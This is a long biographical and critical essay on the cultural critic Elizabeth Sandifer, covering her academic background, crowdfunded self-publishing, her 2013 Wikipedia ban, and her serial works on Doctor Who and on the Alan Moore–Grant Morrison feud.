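# Elizabeth Sandifer: her career as a critic, from Doctor Who to neoreaction

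## Training in English literature and the move to independent publishing

Elizabeth Sandifer is an American cultural critic who writes long serial works about television and comics, posting the drafts online for free and selling the finished versions as books. She spent most of her early career on two of these works, *TARDIS Eruditorum*, a history of Britain told through the BBC series *Doctor Who*, and *The Last War in Albion*, about the rivalry between the comics writers Alan Moore and Grant Morrison. She comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because of a third, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Its subjects are Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on clear reasoning and the dangers of AI drew together the online rationalist community, and Mencius Moldbug and Nick Land, who belong to neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement of online writers. Sandifer reads all three as a literary critic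 reads authors, and her training explains much of her approach. Her earlier books and interviews appeared under a different first name.

### Academic work

Sandifer graduated from the College of Wooster, according to an author note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *They Might Be Giants' Flood*. By about 2007 she was a doctoral student in English at the University of Florida, specialising in media theory. She was also managing editor of ImageTexT, an academic journal about comics, whose *Notes on Contributors* gives her research subject as "the self-definition of emerging media". She finished the doctorate and introduced herself on her blog as a "hopeless geek" with a PhD in English focusing on media studies, as quoted in Flick Filosopher's *Doctor Who thing of the day*. These notes do not give her thesis title, the year of her degree or any teaching post.

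She applied this training in two journal articles. In one, *Out of the Screen and Into the Theater*, Sandifer (2011) examined 3-D film, which the industry hypes every few decades and film scholars mostly ignore. She argued that 3-D violates the basic metaphor of film, so it can succeed for short periods as a spectacle but does not serve serious storytelling. The article's subtitle calls 3-D film a "demo", or a display of what a medium can do. This makes the subject closely related to her Florida research.

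The other article, *When Real Things Happen to Imaginary Tigers*, discusses *Calvin and Hobbes*, Bill Watterson's newspaper strip about a boy and his toy tiger. Before turning to the strip, Sandifer observes that several fields of theory had been moving from ideas about space to ideas about time. She cites Christopher Castiglia's objection that scholars had become fascinated with "queer space" and neglected queer memory. Her later method, which she calls psychochronography, may have begun with this interest in time. It is modeled on psychogeography, a practice of the French Situationists that Moore and the novelist Iain Sinclair took up. Psychogeographers explore a city by unusual routes and write about what they find, while Sandifer explores cultural history by following a single work through it.

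The 3-D article appeared in the same year she began TARDIS Eruditorum, so her academic and independent careers overlapped for a while. In February 2015, Adam Writes Everything (2015), the blog of a reader who had also left academia, described her as a former university academic. The reader credited her with showing him that he could leave the university without giving up intellectual work. In 2016 she called herself an "ex-humanities academic".

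### The Nintendo Project, *A Golden Thread* and *Flood*

On a blog called The Nintendo Project, Sandifer set out to write about every game for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console, in alphabetical order. She told Jessica Greenlee, in an interview for the website FanboyNation, that she had aimed at "strange and slightly mystical readings" of the games. She said the project "ran aground" because she ran out of interesting things to say about such a narrow part of the medium. The alphabetical order probably made this harder, since consecutive games might share only a first letter and each entry had to start from scratch. The subjects of her books have long histories that can be followed chronologically, and she told Greenlee that she chose both *Doctor Who* and Wonder Woman partly because they had run for so long.

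*A Golden Thread* (2013) is Elizabeth Sandifer's critical history of Wonder Woman. William Moulton Marston, a Harvard-educated psychologist, created the character during the Second World War as propaganda for his theory that the world would be much better if men submitted to women. In Sandifer's account, DC Comics spent the six decades after Marston's death in 1947 trying to remove the character's strange qualities, but they kept reappearing.

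She had planned to call the book *Paradise Dungeons* and to trace how Marston's mixture of bondage and utopia changed over the decades. But she told the comics site Mindless Ones in 2013 that she had overestimated how much of Marston's approach would survive his departure. His successor, Robert Kanigher, wrote the comics for some twenty years and removed nearly everything interesting from the character. The book became a history of how Marston's ideas were suppressed and later returned. Its new title refers to both Wonder Woman's lasso and a Pete Seeger song about utopia.

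In the same interview, while discussing superheroes and the atomic bomb, Sandifer made a remark that anticipates her later subjects, though AI did not come up. She said utopianism and eschatology are two sides of the same coin, because both assume that some enormous event will transform society and they differ only over whether people get a happy ending or "all die horribly". She thought utopian hopes had been fading since Hiroshima because most of the plausible events of that kind now looked lethal.

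Sandifer wrote *Flood* with the musician and academic S. Alexander Reed, a friend from high school. The book is about the 1990 album of that name by the American band They Might Be Giants. Bloomsbury published it in November 2013 in its 33⅓ series of short books on single albums, according to This Might Be Wiki's *They Might Be Giants' Flood*. Reed and Sandifer explain the band's appeal to geeks through "flooding", their word for an aesthetic of excess in which a song holds more ideas and references than a listener can sort. According to the publisher's summary on the Atomic Books site, geek identity can be a playful, excessive way of making and interpreting things, and does not depend on hobbits or Spock ears. On this view, the album found its audience just as the early technology boom was widening the choices open to brainy teenagers.

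The reviewer for Cyclic Defrost (2014) enjoyed the close listening but thought the metaphor tied everything together a little too neatly, as if the album were a tightly built concept record and not a sprawling mess. Sandifer had more or less conceded the point in advance, telling Mindless Ones that a book of this kind is "a lie constructed to tell an interesting story" and that nobody can really explain the whole of the 1990s through one album.

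### How she earns a living

In *Flood*, Reed and Sandifer pay close attention to how They Might Be Giants worked. The band ran Dial-A-Song, a telephone line that played a song to anyone who called, and had to produce new material constantly to keep it supplied. Sandifer's own criticism depends on a similar need for constant new material.

Sandifer publishes her essays free on her blog, then revises them, adds new ones and sells the collection as a book. For three years she posted three *TARDIS Eruditorum* essays a week, and for nearly a year she wrote five blog posts a week in total, until she cut the *Doctor Who* essays to two because other projects were running late (Sandifer, 2014, *Saturday Waffling (March 22nd, 2014)*). She described the blog to Greenlee as a rough draft in public and the book as the definitive edition. One advantage of the book is that she can introduce a theme early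 and return to it, because she has already written the last essays on a period by the time she revises the first.

A print-on-demand service manufactures Sandifer's books, so she does not have to pay for a large print run. She told Mindless Ones that she split the years of Tom Baker, the longest-serving star of *Doctor Who*, across two volumes partly because a real break falls there, but more immediately because the printer could not bind more than 828 pages. Publishing this way is also faster. She believed that Tim Hanley had finished his book on Wonder Woman before she finished hers, but he had a conventional publisher and hers came out first. In *Some Hastily Sketched Thoughts On Amazon and Hatchette* (2014), she made clear that she did not object to conventional publishers on principle.

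Sandifer has raised money for new volumes on Kickstarter, where backers pay only if total pledges reach a stated goal. She sets the goal low and promises to write more if pledges reach higher totals, called "stretch goals". For the seventh *Doctor Who* volume, Eruditorum Press' *TARDIS Eruditorum Volume 7 Kickstarter* asked for $2,000, with a further target at every $1,000 up to $14,000. Reaching them all would have added thirteen essays, and the $10,000 target was for an interview with the novelist Kate Orman. The goal for the eighth volume was $5,000. In Eruditorum Press' *TARDIS Eruditorum Volume 8 Kickstarter*, Sandifer attributed the increase largely to what she had learned about the cost of shipping physical rewards. Essays summing up each era were promised by $7,000, three on a single short-lived version of the Doctor began at $8,000, and a set on the series' contradictory continuity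 began at $11,000.

Patreon, where readers pay a creator regularly, provides Sandifer with income between books. She opened her account in August 2014 to fund reviews of one season of *Doctor Who*, charging per post. By the following February, patrons were pledging $279 per post, according to Eruditorum Press' *Saturday Waffling (February 6th, 2015)* (2015). She promised one post a week while pledges stayed above $200, and two a week at $400, charging for only one of them.

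In late 2019, in Eruditorum Press' *The Tiny Pressure of My Thumb, Enough to Break the Glass*, Sandifer offered a series called Dalek Eruditorum if pledges reached $650 by 15 December. Its thirteen essays would treat *Doctor Who* as the record of a civilisation half aware that it is destroying itself. Pledges had already passed $650 when the post went up, but they then stalled at $667, and in Eruditorum Press' *Where Things Stand* she noted that the series was still only at its basic length.

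According to that same update, volume seven still needed three more essays, all of which required watching a lot of television. LibraryThing's *Elizabeth Sandifer* dates volume six to 2015 and volume seven to 2020. In April 2023, Sandifer wrote in *A Major Update Regarding My Patreon* that she had produced five posts a month for years and that the pace had become unmanageable now that she was writing more fiction. Patreon could not convert a per-post account into a monthly one, so she closed both her accounts, one for criticism and one for her comic *Britain a Prophecy*, and started again from nothing.

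The two accounts had together brought in roughly $4,000 a month before costs. By the time she wrote the announcement, her monthly income had fallen by 90 per cent. The new account starts at $5 a month, which buys her essays, short fiction and ebooks. Patrons who pay $50 also get printed books, and those who pay $100 can choose something for her to review. She also gave up Kickstarters that promised a lot of extra material, because they made new books "drag out indefinitely". She had worked free of editors and hiring committees, but for almost nine years she had been paid by the piece.

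### From personal blog to Eruditorum Press

In late 2013 an interviewer for Mindless Ones still directed readers to a website under Sandifer's own name. Eruditorum Press later replaced that site, taking its name from her *Doctor Who* project, whose title is a pun on *Acta Eruditorum*, an early German scientific journal. The date of the change is uncertain, and in her biography on the new site Sandifer jokes that she is "not really sure why she did that" and apologises for the inconvenience.

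In the interview with Greenlee, Sandifer said she had been running guest essays by people who she thought could handle a topic better than she could, and she wanted to do more to bring other people's work to the public. Jack Graham, a Marxist blogger whom she called the great polemicist of *Doctor Who* fandom, had written for her about the BBC fantasy series *Merlin* and had taken a harsher view than she did of *Doctor Who* under Steven Moffat, then its head writer. Graham later wrote for Eruditorum Press. Alison Campbell contributed mystical readings of science fiction, including an essay on the television series *Lost*. Sandifer also worked with collaborators on the books. One was a game-book, announced in Eruditorum Press' *Recursive Book Launch*, that grew out of one of her *Doctor Who* essays, and they imitated the design of old Choose Your Own Adventure paperbacks for it.

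When TARDIS Eruditorum ended its first run in February 2015, the blog already resembled a small magazine. That week it carried a new series on *Game of Thrones*, comics reviews, an audio post and the next part of The Last War in Albion. The Last War in Albion remains the site's main serial, alongside further essays on *Doctor Who*. Sandifer used to publish free drafts first and sell the books afterwards, but some of her work now goes to paying readers first. Under the 2023 scheme, patrons could read her essays on Jodie Whittaker's years as the Doctor well before their planned 2024 release on the site, and she reserved her reviews of the next era for patrons.

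### The Wikipedia dispute

Sandifer also published reporting on her blog, and in the autumn of 2013 she lost her place on Wikipedia because of it. She was a long-standing contributor there and an administrator. Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who had leaked documents to WikiLeaks, had announced that she was a woman and given her new name, and Wikipedia's editors promptly retitled its article on her. Hern (2013) reported in *Chelsea Manning gets put back in the closet by Wikipedia* that administrators then reversed the change, saying it lacked consensus. A second discussion restored the new title, but by then the dispute had gone to the arbitration committee, an elected panel that could ban editors.

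Sandifer attacked the panel's ruling in Eruditorum Press' *Wikipedia Goes All-In on Transphobia*. She accused the committee of punishing people for calling out transphobia, and of treating trans advocates who edited openly more harshly than US military employees who edited covertly. She also argued that Wikipedia's users dream that the right set of rules will make the encyclopedia write itself, but in practice use their intelligence to manipulate the rules. She was criticizing an online community's faith in its own method some time before she wrote about the rationalists.

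Sandifer published the name, location and employer of one editor in the dispute to support the charge of a double standard. The ed17 and Lih (2013) reported in *Alleged "outing" of editor's personal information leads to Wikipedia ban* that the committee voted nine to two that she had broken policy, eight to three to remove her administrator's powers, and seven to three, with one abstention, to ban her. An arbitrator who edits as Newyorkbrad called it unacceptable for an administrator to escalate a disagreement on the site by publicising a colleague's identity, workplace and location. Kirill Lokshin, who dissented, replied that the committee could not treat the man's identity as private when he was giving statements to the press under his real name. David Fuchs thought the post poorly reasoned but voted against the ban because conduct outside Wikipedia is generally not enough to justify sanctions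 on it.

Sandifer said that she had worked from a careful reading of the editor's own edits, and that the disclosure was in the public interest. She also said that the committee wanted to intimidate her out of reporting critically on it, and that it had misrepresented its conversations with her before the ban. Her suspicion is somewhat more plausible because the penalty was severe for a post on a personal blog. Her defence is weakest on the disclosure of the editor's employer. He had made his own name public, but The ed17 and Lih found that the details of his job did not seem to have been widely known until she published them.

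## A history of Britain told through Doctor Who

*TARDIS Eruditorum* is Sandifer's history of *Doctor Who*, with an essay on every televised story in order of broadcast. The BBC first showed the series in November 1963, the day after President Kennedy was assassinated. Its hero, the Doctor, travels through time and space in the TARDIS, a machine that looks from outside like a police telephone box. When the Doctor is about to die, he changes into a new person, so a new actor can take over the part. The BBC cancelled the series in 1989 and brought it back in 2005, with one television film in between. Sandifer points out in *The Best of TARDIS Eruditorum* that official stories in some form still came out every year.

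Sandifer's essays headed "Time Can Be Rewritten" cover novels and audio plays that later writers set in an earlier Doctor's time. Those headed "Pop Between Realities, Home in Time for Tea" cover other television and culture of the period. In an Eruditorum Press post launching the first book, about William Hartnell's years as the Doctor, she listed four extra "Time Can Be Rewritten" essays and some short answers to questions such as whether Hartnell was a bigot. The essays vary widely in length. The one on *The Deadly Assassin* (1976) runs to 12,716 words and opens with the videotape on her shelf, which leads her to a history of bookshelves and her memory of the order in which she acquired her books.

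Sandifer began the project in early 2011, at three essays a week. She told Greenlee that she would stop at the end of Matt Smith's time as the Doctor, because she would soon run out of episodes if she went further. She hoped to get there by the summer of 2014 but finished in February 2015. She later returned to the blog to cover Smith's successor, Peter Capaldi, starting with his first story, *Deep Breath*. By late November 2023 she had covered Jodie Whittaker's first two seasons for her paying readers, according to Eruditorum Press' *T-5*.

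The books are far behind the blog. Eruditorum Press' *Book Launch and the Rani* announced volume seven, which has more than 600 pages on Sylvester McCoy's Doctor and the novels that continued his adventures after the show was cancelled. Volume eight, which was almost ready to ship in November 2023, covers Paul McGann and Christopher Eccleston and so reaches 2005. Sandifer had earlier planned eleven volumes, ten on *Doctor Who* and one on its spin-offs and *Sherlock*.

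### A walk through time

The blog's subtitle is "A Psychochronography in Blue". Sandifer explained the word to Greenlee by describing a thirteen-mile walk down Manhattan, from Broadway Bridge to Battery Park. The walker goes slowly, avoids the major roads and looks at the apartment complexes and chain restaurants to get a feel for how the city fits together. This practice is called psychogeography. Iain Sinclair did it by following the M25 motorway around London, and in Alan Moore's comic *From Hell* a murderer takes an occult tour of the city's landmarks. Sandifer's version goes through British history, with *Doctor Who* as the route. The walker misses most of the territory and sees the rest in an odd order, but the route is a real one. Sandifer later took the same approach to British comics.

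Sandifer distinguishes her project from reviewing and from the history of how the BBC made the programme, which other writers had already told well. She studies *Doctor Who* as a cultural object, and through it a particular vision of the United Kingdom in which the mainstream and the marginal have an unusual relationship. The series suits this purpose because it constantly depicts the past and the future, and she thinks these depictions reveal what preoccupied people in Britain at the time.

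Her essay on *The Hand of Fear* (1976) is a good example. Sandifer counts stories, where most histories would dwell on the departure of Elisabeth Sladen, who played the popular companion Sarah Jane Smith. From *The War Machines* in 1966 up to this point, 28 of 60 stories had involved a threat to contemporary Britain (about 47 per cent). From the next story until the cancellation, only 11 of 72 did (15 per cent). She concludes that *Doctor Who* had stopped taking place in the viewer's own world by default. She notes that the exact numbers depend on what one includes, but the drop is large and anyone can check it.

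### *The Mind Robber*, step by step

Most of the essays rely more on interpretation than on counting. The one on *The Mind Robber*, a 1968 story with Patrick Troughton as the Doctor, appears in Sandifer's *Tardis Eruditorum Vol. 2*. She starts with the date, 14 September, and the pop charts, where the Beatles are at number one with "Hey Jude" and Mary Hopkin will replace them two weeks later. Next she lists the news: Apollo 7 takes a crew into space, Panama has a revolution, and rioting follows a civil rights march in Derry at the start of the Troubles. She turns to the episode only after this, with the words "While on television".

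In the story, the TARDIS malfunctions and strands the Doctor and his companions in the Land of Fiction, where stories are real. The Land's ruler, a writer of schoolboy serials, wants the Doctor to replace him. Because other critics had already praised the surrealism and the debts to children's literature, Sandifer focuses instead on an accident of production. The previous story had finished an episode early, so the script editor, Derrick Sherwin, hastily wrote an extra opening episode for this one. With only the TARDIS and a white void for sets, he wrote a lot about the ship's equipment, including its mercury-filled "fluid links", which Sandifer associates with an earlier writer, David Whitaker.

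Sandifer reads Whitaker's idea of the series as alchemical. In alchemy, she explains, a symbol and the thing it represents are interchangeable, and mercury is an especially powerful symbol. She borrows a distinction from Lawrence Miles and Tat Wood, whose *About Time* is a multivolume guide to the series. For them, science fiction is about people's relationship with tools, and fantasy is about their relationship with symbols and language. By that test, *Doctor Who* is closer to fantasy. Sandifer also finds the alchemical idea in a 2010 episode in which the image of a monster is itself a monster.

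She next considers why the Land of Fiction would want the Doctor, who has never shown any literary ambition. Gulliver, who lives there, calls him a traitor to the Land, which he could be only if he came from it. The travellers are also in danger of becoming fictional, which makes sense only if they are partly fictional already. Since the first episode, the Doctor has explained the TARDIS by comparing it with television. Sandifer concludes that he is the Land's intended master, who ran away to live in stories instead of writing them. Months later, *The War Games* gave him a rather similar official origin as a runaway from the Time Lords. She thinks her theory explains why *Doctor Who* can never end, because it makes the Doctor every story that anyone could tell.

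This reading is entertaining but weakly supported. Sandifer admits that Gulliver can speak only in lines from Swift, so his use of the word "traitor" may mean very little. She also makes little use of the history that opens the essay. She never mentions Derry or Panama again, and she returns to the upheavals of 1968 only in a late remark that the programme's cultural foundations were crumbling all over the world. She also says the Troubles lasted twenty years, when they lasted about thirty. Sandifer told Mindless Ones that writing from America gave her a different perspective on Britain, and that every few weeks a commenter pointed out something she had missed that any British person would have known.

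### Whitaker and the standard of evidence

Whitaker is important throughout the early project. He wrote *The Edge of Destruction* (1964), in which the travellers wake up confused and turn on one another until Barbara, a schoolteacher, realises that the TARDIS is trying to warn them. Sandifer considers it crucial that Barbara is the one who understands the ship is partly sentient. The blogger cdogzilla (2013) called Sandifer Whitaker's "greatest champion".

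The interviewer for Mindless Ones raised the common objection that Sandifer builds elaborate theories on facts too weak to support them. For example, most of the evidence for Whitaker's interest in alchemy comes from a single interview of doubtful origin. Sandifer called the criticism "completely and devastatingly fair". But she said the making of *Doctor Who* is so well documented that anyone who wants the facts can easily find them. She aimed "to not be wrong, and to be interesting". Whatever Whitaker believed, his scripts read well as alchemy. But so do those of Steven Moffat, who took over the series in 2010, and she accepted that this gave the reading little value as biography.

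Her reply answers about half of the objection, since a script can support a reading that its writer never thought of, and a critic can notice mercury in the TARDIS without interviewing him. But in the *Mind Robber* essay Sandifer refers to Whitaker's "alchemical conception of the series", which is a claim about what he thought. When she revised the first volume, she reworked her essays on two of his stories in light of his "visionary genius" and added another about him as a writer. If the reading fits Moffat equally well, it cannot show that Whitaker had a special vision. "Not wrong" is also an easy standard to meet when nothing could count against the theory. A harder test would be whether Whitaker's scripts support an alchemical reading better than those of other writers from the 1960s.

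Sandifer thought the real weak point was her decision to treat *Doctor Who* as a "quasi-sentient" story that embodies a primal force in British culture. She also said she found it much easier to write 4,000 words of interpretation, or misinterpretation, about the early 1970s than about the modern series. She thinks the modern episodes are better made, but they leave fewer loose ends for her to interpret. Some of the richness she finds in the old stories probably comes from gaps she fills herself.

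### *The Talons of Weng-Chiang*

Sandifer's reading of *The Talons of Weng-Chiang* (1977) stays much closer to British history. In the story, Tom Baker's Doctor, dressed as Sherlock Holmes, investigates murders in Victorian London. One of the villains is a Chinese stage magician, played by a white actor in make-up and modelled on Fu Manchu, the Chinese mastermind of Sax Rohmer's thrillers. Robert Holmes wrote the story, which was the last of Philip Hinchcliffe's three seasons as producer.

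Sandifer considers the story brilliant and also "appallingly racist". She explained the combination to Mindless Ones by describing the years that led up to it. In her view, British culture was at a low point, between glam rock and punk and between the Three-Day Week of 1974 and the strikes of the Winter of Discontent in 1978–79, and no artistic movement wanted to go forward. *Doctor Who* turned inward and drew its horror from the past, so that under Hinchcliffe ancient threats kept returning, even ones that viewers had never seen before. She finds this compelling, but says it also meant that when Holmes revived some old genres for a romp, he did not consider the implications of doing Fu Manchu in 1977. She attributes both the story's confidence and its racism to a programme so absorbed in its own vision that it "completely forgets that there's a culture out there".

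She then treats the story as the end of an era. The BBC removed Hinchcliffe, and Sandifer attributes this to the same inattention to the outside world, which let Mary Whitehouse, a campaigner against sex and violence on television, outmanoeuvre him. His successor, Graham Williams, had orders to make the programme milder. Sandifer ended her fourth volume there and called the first four books the "imperial phase" of *Doctor Who*.

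Her posts from this part of the blog support some of the argument. The drop in stories about contemporary Britain begins in the same season as *Talons*. Her news summaries for that season often mention punk, from a festival at the 100 Club in September 1976 to the Sex Pistols' notorious television interview that December, and she remarks that she can discuss it properly once *Doctor Who* makes it relevant. Other evidence counts against her argument. She describes *Children of the Stones*, a children's serial that ITV showed in early 1977, as a sort of lost story of the Hinchcliffe era, so *Doctor Who* was not the only programme preoccupied with a haunted past. The link between the racism and the sacking is also weaker than she suggests. Whitehouse complained that the series was too violent and frightening for children, and a less racist *Talons* would not have satisfied her.

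### Fans, politics and reviewers

Sandifer said in the same interview that she still got a lot of criticism for reading the series politically, often from fans who wanted to act as though nothing political had ever happened in it. She dismissed this as nonsense. Yet she shares much of their obsessiveness, and loves inventing continuity theories that none of the series' writers thought of. She also starts from their belief that *Doctor Who* is the most important thing in the world, and sees that as a reason to connect it with politics.

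*Talons* causes particular trouble because so many fans love it. Sandifer's first volume also discusses whether *The Celestial Toymaker* (1966) is "irredeemably racist", according to the blurb on BookWyrm, but fans like that story much less. CultBox's *Doctor Who fandom, The Talons Of Weng Chiang, and racism* suggests that fans who hear *Talons* called racist take it as an accusation that they are racist for enjoying it. The CultBox writer thinks people can like its comic double act, Jago and Litefoot, without being racist. Sandifer's praise for *Talons* depends on a similar distinction.

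The argument became heated in August 2018, when Marcus Hearn defended *Talons* in *Doctor Who Magazine* as a product of its time. Dale Smith, who decided that day to write a book about the story, kept seeing people claim that nobody in 1977 knew it was racist, citing as evidence that *The Black and White Minstrel Show* was still on in prime time. Smith knew that neither point was as clear-cut as its supporters thought. The minstrel show also complicates Sandifer's argument, because if blackface was still mainstream entertainment, Holmes was sharing a British prejudice more than losing touch with British culture.

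Eruditorum Press reprinted *One Of Us Is Yellow*, an essay by the novelist Kate Orman on the racism of *Talons*. Near the start, Orman quotes a Chinese fan who found the story too horrible to finish. A week later, in *Fragile Talons, Part 1*, also published by Eruditorum Press, Jack Graham argued that the whole exchange had been about people's comfort, and that *Talons* ought to make them uncomfortable.

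People who had written for or about the series praised Sandifer's work. Rob Shearman, who wrote the 2005 episode *Dalek*, found her "hugely persuasive" and wished he had read her before covering the same story in his own guide, *Running Through Corridors*. The blogger Neil Perryman said that she made serious points about how television was made and watched in the 1960s, while he and his co-writer bickered about the length of Barbara's skirts. Paul Cornell, who also wrote for the programme, joked that he might perform her essay on *The Three Doctors* at a convention and that the first three rows would get wet. These comments appear on pages selling her books, so they don't show what less friendly readers thought. Her audience was small at first, a couple of thousand people by her own estimate when the first volume came out. The blogger at Minor Thoughts discovered the project only through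 that book and found her an entertaining writer.

Sandifer measures her own work against *About Time*, Miles and Wood's guides to *Doctor Who*. In Eruditorum Press' *Pop Between Realities, Home in Time for Tea 67 (About Time)*, she wrote that she discovered the guides a few essays into the blog and would probably have been too intimidated to start if she had known of them earlier. Miles and Wood were already trying to explain everything about the series, which left her the easier job of responding to them. Years later, in Eruditorum Press' *About Time 4.1 (And Other Reviews)*, she called *TARDIS Eruditorum* the only other real criticism of the series that people would mention "in the same breath". She also thought the new edition of *About Time* was too long for most purposes, though her own essay on *Logopolis* runs to about seventeen thousand words.

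## Alan Moore and Grant Morrison as rivals in a magical war

*The Last War in Albion* is Sandifer's history of British comics since the late 1970s, told through two writers who dislike each other. Alan Moore, from Northampton, England, wrote *Watchmen*, a superhero story about the Cold War, and *V for Vendetta*, about an anarchist who fights a fascist British government. Grant Morrison, from Glasgow and six years younger, wrote *Animal Man* and *The Invisibles* and later worked on Batman and Superman. Both started out in small British magazines and became famous writing for DC Comics in New York.

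Both also practise magic, of the kind the Open University associates with occultism and paganism. Moore and his late friend Steve Moore (no relation) wrote a guide to it that runs to more than 400 pages. Publishers Weekly describes the book as part history of ritual magic and part practical instruction. Morrison prefers chaos magic, which borrows gods and rituals from any tradition, and has described *The Invisibles* as a spell in the form of a comic.

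The quarrel goes back to the 1980s, when Moore stopped writing the superhero strip *Marvelman* for the magazine *Warrior*. Pádraig Ó Méalóid, who has investigated the feud for the comics site The Beat, quotes Morrison's story of a chance to take over the strip. Morrison says Moore sent a letter telling Morrison to "back off", adding that he did not want to sound like a mafia hitman. Moore has his own version, and Ó Méalóid found it hard to date either one exactly.

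### Why magic

In *The Last War in Albion Interview*, a set of answers to readers' questions from May 2014, Sandifer said she described the feud as an occult war because it was sensational and because she liked the idea of treating both writers' beliefs in magic "entirely seriously". She chose "Albion", an old name for Britain, to suggest that they are fighting over somewhere that isn't quite a real place. Calling it the "last" war makes it sound like finished history that she can describe dispassionately, though she admits that she doesn't. She suspects it is the last war only in the sense that the First World War was the war to end all wars.

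Sandifer writes about magic as if it caused historical events. In a recap on Eruditorum Press, she says that *Watchmen* ended the Cold War and replaced it with a magical one, "for complicated reasons involving William S. Burroughs and the weak nuclear force". This is a deadpan joke, not a serious explanation of 1989. But Moore and Morrison both believe that a story can change the world, and a history that left this out would miss much of what they thought they were doing.

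Sandifer also draws on Moore's theory of "ideaspace", in which ideas occupy a kind of territory that people can travel through. She told Mindless Ones that if the theory is any use, it must be possible to navigate history like a physical space, which is the premise of her psychochronography. Because she works with Moore's theory, she probably finds him easier to explain than Morrison.

### Northampton and the empire

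In the same interview, she gave her thesis that, underneath the insults, the feud embodies a tension in British culture between burrowing into a place and expanding outwards. She links the first impulse to Britain's tradition of eccentric, magical spaces hidden in ordinary ones, and the second to its tradition of conquering the world.

For Sandifer, Moore represents burrowing into a place and Morrison represents expansion beyond it. By 2013 Moore had decided never to leave Britain again and to leave Northampton as rarely as possible. His first novel, *Voice of the Fire*, is about the Northampton area, and his second, *Jerusalem*, is far longer and covers a much smaller part of it. Sandifer struggled to name anything Morrison wrote after the early comic *St. Swithin's Day* that felt rooted in Scotland, and she considered *The Invisibles* as American as it was British. She didn't mean to make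 Morrison the villain, since in her view every other British comics writer of the period also wanted to get out. Most of them fall between the two. Warren Ellis, for example, works mainly for American publishers but burrows into American places as if they were British.

The thesis fits the two writers as they were in 2013 much better than it fits their earlier careers. Moore started at DC several years before Morrison and made his American reputation with *Swamp Thing*, about a monster in the Louisiana swamps. His *Watchmen* takes place mostly in New York. Morrison's early work included *Captain Clyde*, a local newspaper strip about an unemployed superhero in Glasgow. A reader comparing that strip with Moore's first comics for DC might easily have reversed the two roles. Sandifer could reply that Moore burrowed into Louisiana as Ellis did into New York, but that would make burrowing a way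 of writing that has little to do with staying at home.

The comparison with empire is also difficult because the powerful companies in this story are American, as Sandifer's chapter on Captain Britain shows. Marvel's comics first reached Britain as ballast on ships, and in 1972 the company set up a British branch to sell them properly. Four years later it launched "Britain's very own superhero", with a writer who had left the country too young to remember it and an artist who had been there once on holiday. Within sixteen issues Marvel had to bring in Captain America to prop the series up, and it cancelled the series at issue 39. Sandifer blames the lack of a real connection with Britain, which supports her belief that a sense of place matters. But it is hard to see Morrison as an imperialist for later working in the same American industry.

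When Sandifer's readers discussed why some older writers were so hostile to Morrison, one remarked that people sometimes just irritate each other. Sandifer more or less accepts this simpler explanation for the feud between Moore and Morrison. She told Mindless Ones that the real feud was "a petty spat between two geniuses" too similar to get along, and that she aimed to inflate it into a symbol for every question about creativity. Her thesis therefore works best as a way of comparing the comics, and it doesn't have to explain why the two writers fell out.

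### Who had the idea first

Much of the feud is about who copied whom, which Sandifer finds a "rather banal" way to discuss influence. She argues that anyone who traces an influence back will find more sources than they expected, so a claim to have had an idea first is murky at best. She also wants to show that a work can be open about its influences and still be new.

Her best example is Gideon Stargrave, the hero of some of Morrison's first professional strips, which appeared in the magazine *Near Myths* in the late 1970s. Stargrave closely resembles Jerry Cornelius, the dandyish adventurer of a series of novels by Michael Moorcock, and Moorcock angrily accused Morrison of theft. In Eruditorum Press' *This Zen-Crazed Aerial Madman Just Won’t Take No For An Answer*, Sandifer says the influence is almost too obvious to mention, then considers where else Morrison could have found it. A film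 of the first Cornelius novel came out in 1973, and Morrison has cited it as equal in importance to the books. Jon Pertwee was then playing the Doctor as a dandy in a ruffled shirt, and Sandifer describes David Bowie's glam period as a Cornelius story performed in real life. A teenager at the end of the 1970s could therefore have learned the style without reading the novels.

Moorcock also drew on earlier work. He named the *commedia dell'arte*, the Italian theatre of stock characters, as a chief influence, along with Burroughs and the English novelist Ronald Firbank, who was himself imitating Oscar Wilde.

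Sandifer then turns to Bryan Talbot, another contributor to *Near Myths*. In the mid-1970s Talbot had drawn a seven-page strip about an adventurer called Luther Arkwright, which she considers an undisguised copy of Cornelius. Like Morrison's second Stargrave story, it has motorbikes, an alternate history and the church as the villain. Talbot later accused Morrison of plagiarising his kung fu fight with a fascist archbishop. The strip also mentioned parallel worlds, almost in passing, and this idea came to interest Talbot. He made Arkwright more austere, replaced the cartoonish drawing with dense, shadowy linework, and developed the strip into *The Adventures of Luther Arkwright*. Moore called Talbot "a crucial stepping stone", and Ellis thought the book the most influential British graphic novel ever. Moorcock wrote an introduction for it.

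In the comments under the post, a reader gave Sandifer's argument some unexpected support by pointing out that Moorcock had also written a Cornelius comic strip for the underground newspaper *International Times* in the late 1960s. Sandifer had missed the strip in her research and said she would track it down immediately.

She handles the accusations themselves less well. Morrison could still have copied one particular fight even if a whole generation was writing about dandies in parallel worlds. Sandifer says Talbot "overstates the case" but does not compare the two scenes. She also doesn't address why Moorcock welcomed Talbot's version and attacked Morrison's, which several of her readers thought was the interesting part.

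Sandifer is more careful when Moore is the one accused. Morrison has claimed that Moore took a good deal from *Superfolks*, a 1977 novel by Robert Mayer that Ó Méalóid describes as part superhero satire and part story of a middle-aged man coming to terms with his life. In Eruditorum Press' *She was just somebody who had to get out*, Sandifer relies on Ó Méalóid's check of these claims. He found that nearly every similarity was exaggerated or involved an idea someone else had used earlier. The exception is one of Moore's Superman stories, which has the same hidden villain as the novel, a magical imp. Sandifer argues that Moore and Mayer were doing to superheroes what Moorcock and his contemporaries had already done to science fiction. She thinks somebody was bound to try it, so who came first is "almost beside the point".

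Moore has sometimes thought that copying mattered. In Eruditorum Press' *I Must Protect This Bag of Meat*, Sandifer discusses two of his early stories for the weekly comic *2000 AD*. One accidentally has nearly the same title as a Norman Spinrad story, but Moore was happy to reprint it because the plots have nothing in common. He asked for the other to be left out of a collection after he reread a story by R. A. Lafferty. He evidently believes there is a line between influence and copying, though it is hard to say where it falls.

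### The volumes

Sandifer publishes the work in instalments, like the comics it discusses. Each post begins with a recap and may stop mid-argument. The post on Stargrave breaks off during a description of Arkwright's visions. She numbers the illustrations continuously, and they had reached 969 by the Eruditorum Press post *A Feast Impending. Our Ruin to Come. It Becomes Symmetry*, the thirty-fourth part of the second volume.

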